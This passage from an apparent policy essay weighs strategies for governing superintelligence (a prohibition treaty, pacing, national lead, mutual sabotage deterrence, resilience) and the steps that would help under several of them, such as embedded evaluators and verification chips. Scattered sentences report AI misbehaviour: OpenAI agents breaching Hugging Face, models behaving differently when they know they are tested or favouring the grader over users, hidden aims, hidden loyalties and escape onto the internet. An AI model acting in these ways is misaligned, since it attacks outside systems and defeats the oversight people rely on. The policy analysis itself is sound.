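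Scher and colleagues dislike the research ban but don't think the treaty would work without it. Better methods have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could do with less than one chip what takes 16 today, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

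The treaty would work only if American and Chinese leaders were worried enough to sign it, inspectors could find hidden chips and secret research, and advanced AI still needed many chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with transparency measures. But the treaty becomes less feasible each year as chips spread and methods improve. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning. The halt could last decades. Before ending it, governments might require strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

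Supporters think rivals could agree because, as an essay for the defence think tank RUSI argues, no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Hunt adds in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that governments racing for a military advantage could lose control of their own military systems. These arguments will persuade only governments that already expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable. Miotti includes uncontrollability in his definition of superintelligence, but a president who thinks American engineers could control it has a strong reason to want it first.

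Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concludes that a ban would require an official institution to build it, which would give sole control to governments that already have armies and police. Scher and colleagues do list a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, and that a halt gives everyone time to design something better. Their reply is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't show that the institution that eventually builds superintelligence would be trustworthy.

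If alignment turns out to be easy, people will have given up years of medical and economic progress and accepted new state surveillance for little in return. If a secret project evades the treaty, the signatories may have to choose between letting it finish first and ending the halt to compete with it.

### Pacing development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they warned that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole industry deliberately, and that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. As Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask for a slowdown now, only for the means to slow down later.

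In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI progress now. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democracies and their AI companies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of the time. They can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Kokotajlo and five co-authors want to spread the transition over many years, perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

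American companies probably can't gain even a year by slowing down alone without losing their lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Working at half speed for a year would use up the same lead, since American companies would make six months of progress while Chinese ones made twelve. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly because China might not push the frontier much further after catching up.

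To gain more time, the United States would have to persuade China to slow down too, or hold it back. Amodei wants to do both. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But holding China back may make it less willing to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies cannot govern risks this large.

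Amodei's first step doesn't depend on China, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun admitting evaluators. Zvi says, however, that they haven't provided the full access they promised. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei may be sincere, but Anthropic's position is a good reason to put any speed limits into law, as he now proposes.

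A deeper objection, for anyone who shares Miotti's view of the danger, is that pacing still leads to superintelligence. If solving alignment takes 20 years and pacing gains two, the same disaster happens two years later. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Zvi also wants to know whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits and safe development is possible. A universal pause would remove only the first of these reasons.

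Companies can slow down within weeks and speed up again just as quickly. This makes pacing cheap to try, but also easy to abandon.

### Keeping a national lead

When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile account, says his administration's policies have the same aim. The administration's July 2025 action plan contains more than 90 measures. David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, justified them by saying that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order in November 2025 compared the task to the Manhattan Project.

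Anthropic has published a fuller defence of a democratic lead. It argues that democracies should lead because leading countries can shape the rules for AI. It also argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power, so their main task is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

This strategy works only if the lead lasts, if companies can develop AI quickly without losing control of it, and if whoever ends up in charge uses the power well. The last condition is far from certain, since Taylor estimated a serious risk that a tiny group would seize power in a dominant United States. The advantage in computing power exists now, but chip factories and power plants take years to build, so the government has to keep investing before it knows how close the race will be.

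The government can easily change the policy by tightening or relaxing export controls. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with those controls. But if companies lose control of a superintelligence while racing, no later government will be able to reverse the result.

Critics say that racing makes disaster more likely for everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark has called an AGI race "a suicide race". Defenders answer that China will carry on whatever America does. Amodei argued similarly in early 2026 that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that both sides can verify.

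### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an American superintelligence would threaten China whether or not the Americans could control it, so China would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and America would do the same to a Chinese one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

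A state could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly use cyberattacks to disable cooling systems or power plants. As a last resort, it could bomb data centres. Defence is difficult because an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and an insider or a hacker could still wreck it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default and doesn't need lengthy treaty negotiations. To keep it from turning into war, they think governments should make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. Governments should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades. As AI makes countries richer, relations might improve enough for them to develop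 superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas one that starts a forbidden AI project may lose only the project. If rivals wreck 70 percent of such projects and each attempt is independent, a state that tries three times has a 1 - 0.7³, or about 66 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. Rivals also have to notice a project before it succeeds, and satellites can show them a large data centre but not a better training method.

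Hendrycks and colleagues say that states can also threaten assets unrelated to AI. Repeated attempts would then put more at risk, but the threats would also bring the two sides closer to war. They add that fear of sabotage gives each side a reason to accept inspections, which would make the standoff more like a treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and because nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. The draft treaty is meant to meet this objection with inspections and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project. The two plans are therefore more alike than their supporters' language suggests, and differ mainly over whether states can verify a halt well enough to agree to one.

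### Resilience and gradual adaptation

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that an AI system's power depends on both its capabilities and what people allow it to do. They therefore think governments should strengthen many ordinary protections, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defensive uses of AI, and avoid drastic measures based on speculative forecasts.

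Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a similar case against Miotti's ban. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but scientists could use the same AI to develop a vaccine, and a ban might prevent both. The article favours government standards like those that made earlier technologies safer, and independent experts to test and approve the most powerful systems.

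Resilience measures have no single deadline. A reporting rule might take a few months to introduce, while replacing every hospital's outdated software could take a decade. Most of these measures are easy to reverse and useful even if AI progress stalls.

Scher and colleagues object that some attacks may be too hard to defend against, and that defenders may fall behind even where they would eventually win. Suppose a new model lets criminals exploit a software flaw within two months, but hospitals need ten months to repair it. They would be exposed for eight months, even if AI later made their software safer. Vaccines have the same problem, because people still have to test, manufacture and distribute them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations makes society more fragile, since everyone then depends on those organisations never failing.

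The breach of Hugging Face weakens the argument from slow adoption, because the agents did damage before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted them. Slow adoption could still give workers and institutions years to adjust. In a joint essay later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI built in the near future would not be normal. They still disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon. If it does, a government that relied on resilience alone will have no treaty and may not know where the chips are.

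### The strategies side by side

The table sets out what each strategy depends on and what people would lose if it failed.

| | Prohibition | Pacing | National lead | Deterrence | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended path** | No superintelligence until it is safe | Superintelligence, but later and with more care | America gets there first | A standoff, then joint development | Gradual change over decades |
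| **What must be true** | Leaders sign, and inspectors can find chips and secret research | A little extra time is enough, and rivals don't overtake | The lead lasts, and fast development stays under control | Rivals notice projects in time, and sabotage doesn't lead to war | AI spreads slowly, and defenders keep up |
| **Window** | Until dangerous AI needs few chips | Until AI can improve itself without people | While America has more computing power | While projects are visible and vulnerable | Different for each defence |
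| **Lead time** | Years of negotiation | Weeks for a company, years for a treaty | Years for factories and power plants | None for the threat, years to make it stable | Months to decades |
| **Loss if wrong** | Years of benefits, or a secret project wins | The same disaster, slightly later | Control of AI, or peace | Peace, or a secret project wins | The chance to stop in time |
| **Reversible?** | Yes, in principle | Easily | The policy is, but its result may not be | Threats are, attacks aren't | Mostly |
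| **Main objection** | States won't give up an advantage | Companies would be policing themselves | Racing endangers everyone | A failed attempt costs too little | Attacks can outrun defences |
| **Reply** | No state gains from AI it can't control | Laws can set the limits | China will race anyway | States can threaten other assets | Concentrating AI is fragile too |

### Disagreements about facts and about values

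Some of these disagreements are about facts. If AI takes decades to transform society, resilience may be enough, and a long ban would needlessly give up large benefits. If AI could soon do all AI research, resilience would come too late to protect against the greatest dangers. The case for pacing depends on alignment being hard enough to need more time but easy enough to solve in the time available. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades should favour prohibition, while someone who thinks companies will solve it without a slowdown has little reason to support pacing.

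Verification and rivals' conduct matter too. A reliable way to detect secret training would strengthen the case for a treaty and weaken the argument that stopping means losing to rivals. People who say they are willing to stop often attach conditions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Hunt. Nobody can tell how many leaders would keep such a promise until they can check on one another.

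People can also agree on every forecast and still choose different strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two American officials accept the following chances:

| | AI takeover | America leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| America races | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| America slows down alone | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Both slow down under a verified treaty | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Both officials give a future led by America a value of 1 and AI takeover a value of 0. Slowing down alone is better than racing if a future led by China is worth more than 0.625. An official who values that future at 0.7, because they think most people would still live well, should slow down. One who values it at 0.5, because they fear a dictatorship that never ends, should not slow down alone but should still sign the treaty, because the treaty is better than racing if a future led by China is worth more than about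 0.45.

They could also disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton decided that a risk above three in a million would be too high. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Scher and colleagues consider 10 percent plainly unacceptable. Other disputes are about liberty and power, such as whether governments should monitor researchers, and whether officials or company executives are more dangerous to put in charge.

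### The cost of delay

Waiting also means more deaths if superintelligence could cure diseases or slow ageing. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors learned to cure it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

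Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, and on that basis finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A much simpler calculation than his shows why. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise gives everyone then alive a much longer life. If developers launch it today, each person has an 80 percent chance of benefiting. If they wait a year, only 99.25 percent of today's people will still be alive, so the risk has to fall to about 19.4 percent for the average person's chance to stay the same. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

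If Amodei is right about what researchers could do with an extra year or two, even people who care only about the present generation should want the delay. A halt of several decades is much harder to justify on those terms. After 30 years at the same death rate, about 20 percent of today's people would have died, so even a halt that removed the risk completely would barely break even. The true death toll would be higher because those people would be aging.

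Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reports that, under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This plan makes sense if researchers learn most from studying the actual system, but it requires developers to stop when the pressure to continue is greatest. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also acknowledges that the best date for superintelligence could be much later if ordinary medicine were about to extend lives considerably.

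The answer changes if future generations count. Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come, as in MacAskill's example, and every life counts equally. About 60 million people would die during a year's delay, but the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by just 0.00006 percentage points, about a ten-thousandth of the reduction needed when only people alive today count. Bostrom's paper leaves future generations out. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse how timing affects existential risk too, and that nobody should choose a date without considering factors he doesn't cover. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a decades-long ban, but only for people who give most weight to those alive today.

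### Which strategies rule out others

A government can combine some of these strategies or move from one to another. Pacing could lead to prohibition, since both need ways to track chips and check what companies are doing. Scher and colleagues plan to reach their treaty in stages. Resilience is compatible with almost every other strategy, unless it means publishing the most powerful models for anyone to download, because they can't be recalled afterwards, even by treaty.

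Keeping a national lead requires tighter security than deterrence allows. To stay ahead, America needs to hide its methods from Chinese spies and protect its data centres from sabotage, but deterrence requires each side to be able to see and disable the other's project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose trying to make AI companies secure against the most capable states, and warn that the attempt could provoke an attack.

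Racing also erodes the trust that an agreement needs. If America spends five years trying to dominate China, Chinese leaders will suspect that any American proposal to stop is a way of preserving its advantage, as the *Global Times* already does. Meanwhile, both sides will build more chips, perhaps in secret facilities, and inspectors will have more to find. A side that gets close to winning will also have less to gain from a bargain. Rivals can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. Amodei himself praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline requires far less trust than opening data centres to inspectors.

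A country that pauses first can usually return to racing, though it may have fallen behind, while one that races first may lose control of AI and never get another chance to pause. This is a good but not decisive reason to choose the slower strategy when the options look about equally promising, because a careless developer could still overtake those who pause.

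## Which smaller steps hold up under several strategies?

Governments may take years to settle on a strategy, but some smaller steps would help under several possible strategies. Inspectors who can find a hidden data centre would help enforce a ban on superintelligence, and would also help two rivals trying to deter each other. The seven kinds of step recommended most often are outside testing, alignment research, verification technology, company security, AI tools for better decisions, checks on the concentration of power, and defences built before a crisis.

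### Outside testing

Companies that control the tests of their own models can make the results look better than they are. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems found out only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score.

Independent testers could warn governments about a dangerous model in time to respond. They could also notice the start of an intelligence explosion, which Todd thinks a company could otherwise keep secret. Both would be useful for a ban, a slowdown or ordinary regulation.

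Outside testing can start quickly if a company agrees to it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need permission to publish.

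METR had some experience reviewing AI companies by then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from models that automate research, and expected the company to revise its public report afterwards.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning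 run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

This is less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. A critic told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

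Independent evaluations can give false assurance when evaluators have only narrow access to a model. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model conceals a dangerous aim, and that tests never raise false alarms. If evaluators with full access would find such an aim 60 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9 percent. If evaluators with narrow access would find it only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17 percent. A regulator who will accept a 10 percent risk should approve the model in the first case but not in the second, even though evaluators found no problem in either.

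Financial ties can also compromise evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Philanthropists could pay evaluators instead, and governments could require companies to give them access. Lawsuits may also produce evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

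Outside testing is one of the few measures that will already be working if AGI arrives in 2027. If AGI arrives much later, whether legislators have required access for outside testers will matter more than voluntary access.

### Alignment research

Companies are likely to have the first AI systems that can do research build and align the next ones, so Todd wants much more alignment work done before research accelerates. That work includes better tests for misaligned behaviour, study of what happens inside models, and ways of using many weaker AI systems to monitor a stronger one. He thinks engineering and operations are rapidly becoming the main shortage, which a funder can help address.

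New methods can take years to reach products. Christiano and his colleagues published a paper on training AI with human feedback in 2017, five years before OpenAI used the technique in ChatGPT. Better monitoring of existing models could take much less time.

By late 2026, researchers had better ways to find alignment problems but no general solution. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed models behave differently when they are aware they are being tested. It also found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for. The field is still small. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on all the items on his list combined, many of which go beyond alignment, while more than 100,000 work on speeding AI up.

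The main danger of alignment research is that it will also speed up AI development, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product. Suppose a project cuts the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point but brings AGI forward by two months, and each lost month of preparation adds 0.3 points. Overall, the project still reduces the risk by 0.4 points. If it brings AGI forward by four months, it increases the risk by 0.2 points. Funders can reduce this danger by favouring tests for deception over methods that mainly make models more useful. This would also avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

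Alignment research is valuable under almost every strategy, including a ban, because governments would need it before they could safely lift the ban. It is most urgent if AGI arrives soon. If AGI arrives later, researchers can do more with help from AI, though they also have more time to spend on the wrong kind of system. Companies have the strongest models, so outside researchers need access to those models as well as money.

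### Technology to verify agreements

Verification would let rivals slow down together without having to trust each other. Some of the same technology could help in an emergency. Todd points out that if an AI system escaped onto the internet, nobody could track all the computing power it might be using or quickly switch it off, but engineers could design chips that make both possible.

The history of nuclear testing shows why the technical work should start before governments are ready to sign. In 1976 scientists at the disarmament talks in Geneva began planning an international network of seismic stations to detect underground explosions. Governments didn't adopt a complete test ban until 1996, and its monitoring system drew on the scientists' work. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

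Features built into chips take even longer to become useful, because the old chips stay in service. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and nobody retires any chips. A feature that goes on sale in January 2029 would cover half of that computing power by January 2030 and seven eighths by January 2032. An agreement needed in 2028 couldn't use the feature, so inspectors would have to rely on counting chips, measuring electricity use and interviewing staff.

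Progress so far is modest. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that can show which country a chip is in. The software could help the United States enforce its export controls, but it can't show what the chip is being used for. The AI Futures Project wants a combination of inspectors and on-chip verification that would work even if the United States and China didn't trust each other.

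A chip that an American company can switch off remotely would give China a reason to refuse it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design the equipment together, or at least be able to take it apart. Philanthropists can pay for prototypes, but only chipmakers and governments can put them into use. The work could be wasted if states never want an agreement, or if developers learn to train dangerous models with very few chips.

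### Security at AI companies

A company that slows down gains little safety if someone steals its model and keeps developing it. Better security therefore makes slowing down more practical, and also helps countries that want to keep their lead. Todd thinks companies probably can't yet keep out a determined national government, but can reduce the number of groups able to steal a model and make theft take longer. Security also has to contain a company's own AI systems, as OpenAI learned when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

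AI is making software harder to secure. Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws that nobody had noticed for years, including one that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws, but it also helps attackers find those that nobody has repaired yet.

Simple improvements might take weeks, but rebuilding a large company's systems takes years. After hackers in China broke into Google in 2009, the company redesigned its network so that it no longer trusted people just because they connected from inside the office. Five years after the attack, it was still moving staff to the new system.

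Security is most valuable if AGI comes soon, because a stolen model or training method could then be decisive. By 2045, several countries would probably have developed similar methods themselves. Companies have to provide most of this security, with help from intelligence agencies against foreign spies.

Tight security can also hide misconduct. Rules meant to stop spies may prevent employees from warning outsiders, and a small group planning to seize power would benefit from the same secrecy. A company that feels safe from theft may also decide to move faster. Giving evaluators secure access inside the company reduces the risk of hidden misconduct, but not the risk that the company speeds up.

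### AI tools for better decisions

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials had almost two weeks to work out what to do. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Leaders may have even less time during an intelligence explosion, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build AI tools now to check arguments, make forecasts and advise officials.

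AI could also help rivals find agreements that they would otherwise miss. Suppose America would accept 45 percent of the benefits of superintelligence and China would accept 40, but neither will reveal its minimum for fear of getting no more than that. Each could tell its minimum to an AI negotiator. The two negotiators would agree how to divide the remaining 15 percent, report only the deal and delete everything else. Both governments would have to trust that the information had really been deleted.

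The evidence for such tools is mixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in early 2025, the best human forecasters still did better than the best models, and in METR's more recent tests, models were weak on work that requires judgement.

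People can build a tool in weeks, but getting officials to use it may take much longer. In 2025, American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest changing the purchasing and privacy rules now and training staff before a crisis. They don't estimate how long this would take.

Governments have to make those changes themselves, while start-ups and philanthropists can build and test the tools. Better models will soon make most of today's software obsolete, but official approval, good data and well-chosen questions will stay useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040.

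These tools can be misused. A leader could use an excellent AI strategic adviser to outmanoeuvre rivals and seize power, and a system that can persuade people to give up false beliefs can probably also persuade them to adopt new ones. The tools may also do little for leaders who choose human advisers for their loyalty and would want the same from AI.

### Checks on the concentration of power

People who seize power usually need others to obey them, and AI could remove that need. One technical check is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a power grab. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a system should do if its instructions are to follow both the American constitution and the president's orders, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Developers have to decide in advance how sure the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If they set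 the bar too high, the system will help with a coup, and if they set it too low, it may disobey a lawful order in an emergency.

Some companies have begun to write such rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But it covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, and a company could secretly train a system to be loyal to one person. Todd therefore wants better tests for hidden loyalties. The AI Futures Project wants companies to log and monitor every request to the models from their chief executives or the president. Those logs would need protection, because whoever controlled them could spy on the users.

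Developers can change a model's rules within months, whereas legal limits usually take years. Congress proposed limiting American presidents to two terms in March 1947, and enough states had ratified the amendment by February 1951. It exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it. Limits on AI-assisted power will likewise be easier to pass before anyone has that power.

Other countries can also provide a check. Todd suggests that Britain, the European Union, Japan, Australia and South Korea build up enough expertise to examine American models and demand stronger safety measures. This would take years, so it is more useful if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later. If AGI arrives in 2027, companies' internal rules may be the only new checks in place. Either way, these measures fit badly with a strategy that gives one government project control of all advanced AI.

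### Defences and safety nets

A new virus could spread widely before doctors notice it. Todd recommends regularly sequencing all the genetic material in sewage and looking for anything growing exponentially, which could reveal a virus nobody had seen before. If infections double every four days, officials warned 20 days earlier would face 1/32 as many cases. Essential workers could then put on protective equipment, and better air filters and ultraviolet lights could slow the spread indoors while scientists developed a vaccine.

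This works only if the equipment already exists. The United States handed out most of its stockpile of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't replaced them when Covid arrived in 2020. Approval can also take time, even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

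Better support for people who lose their jobs to AI, including benefits they keep when they change jobs, would also take years to set up, as Sarma and colleagues warn. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment payments, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate payments as a share of each person's wages. Many people received more than they had earned at work.

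According to MPost's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking*, an OpenAI policy paper goes further, calling for stronger safety nets, possible taxes on automated labour and a public fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth. The article compares the proposed fund to Alaska's oil fund, which was created in 1976 and paid its first dividend in 1982. These are still proposals, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in making AI more popular.

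Governments have to do most of this work, although philanthropists can pay for early trials of disease monitoring. Both kinds of preparation are useful no matter when AGI arrives, because ordinary pandemics and recessions will happen anyway. They matter most to people who favour resilience, but they have some value under every other strategy. However, masks expire, and dangerous viruses can leak from laboratories that study them to defend against them. A public fund could also do harm if citizens came to depend on AI profits and opposed a slowdown that would reduce those profits.

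### Do the published priority lists agree?

Four lists show how much agreement there is: Todd's from July 2026, the AI Futures Project's from 2025, section 6 of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, and the recommendations in the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues.

| | Todd | AI Futures Project | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes |
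| Alignment research | Yes, listed first | Yes, a top priority | Mainly what AI should be aligned with | Yes, as safety research |
| Verification technology | Yes | Yes | In passing | No |
| Company security | Yes | Yes | In passing | Not a main recommendation |
| AI tools for decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, listed first | No |
| Checks on power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defences and safety nets | Mainly biodefence | No | No | Mainly safety nets |

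Only outside testing has clear support on all four lists. Leaving an item off a list doesn't always mean opposing it, because the lists had different purposes. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse deliberately wrote about problems other than alignment, and the AI Futures Project says its list isn't exhaustive.

There is also disagreement about speed. Todd wants to prepare for a slowdown when AI begins to accelerate its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest regulations that would slow the fastest period, but they also mention starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers improve AI methods now, fewer improvements will be left for AI to find later, so the explosion might be slower once it begins. Anyone who wants a ban would consider an earlier start dangerous, and it would leave less time for everything else on the lists.

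The agreement is weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be. Todd says he built his list by looking for points of agreement among the people he most respects, so it partly repeats their views. He and MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours. The AI Futures Project recommends 80,000 Hours, MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, and a fellowship at RAND. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, for his comments and cite Todd's review of AGI forecasts. Open Philanthropy has funded both 80,000 Hours and work on AI at RAND. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, but funders can still shape a field by choosing whom to support.

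An invented example shows how much the independence of the lists matters. Suppose half of all proposed steps are useful, and each list includes 80 percent of the useful steps and 40 percent of the useless ones. If four independent lists include a step, the chance that it is useful rises from 50 to 94 percent. If three of the lists copied the fourth, it rises only to 67 percent. The real lists fall between these two cases.

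Support for a step is more informative when it comes from people with different assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, also want whistleblower protection and defensive uses of AI. President Trump, who opposes most AI regulation, signed an accord with six companies that includes outside auditors. The companies may have agreed in order to avoid stricter laws, so the accord is better evidence that outside testing is politically possible than that it works. Safeguards against a small group seizing power have less support of this kind. Three of the four lists include them, but those three come from the most closely connected authors.

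### What has to start now

The placings below are judgements based on the lead times and dangers described above, not findings from the four lists. Most of the seven kinds of work include both urgent parts and parts that can wait.

| When | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Start now** | Put outside evaluators inside AI companies | They need experience before AI does most of the research |
| | Align the systems that will automate research | Companies will use them to build their successors |
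| | Improve company security | Nobody can take back a stolen model |
| | Build verification prototypes and chip features | Chips without the features will stay in use for years |
| | Limit whom AI systems will obey | Limits are easier to agree before anyone would lose power |
| | Approve AI tools for government use | Approval is slow and will outlast today's models |
| | Set up disease monitoring, mask stockpiles and benefit systems | They have to exist before the crisis |
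| **Wait for a trigger** | Send inspectors to other countries' data centres, once governments reach an agreement | States won't admit them earlier |
| | Raise unemployment benefits, once job losses rise in occupations exposed to AI | The money may not be needed, and payments can start quickly if the systems are ready |
| | Let AI negotiate for governments, once it has a good record on smaller deals | A mistake in a major treaty could be very hard to undo |
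| **Defer** | Build elaborate forecasting software around today's models | Better models will replace it |
| | Decide how much a public AI fund should pay each citizen | Nobody knows how much money there will be |
| | Develop defences against advanced nanotechnology | MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it late, so a few experts are enough for now |

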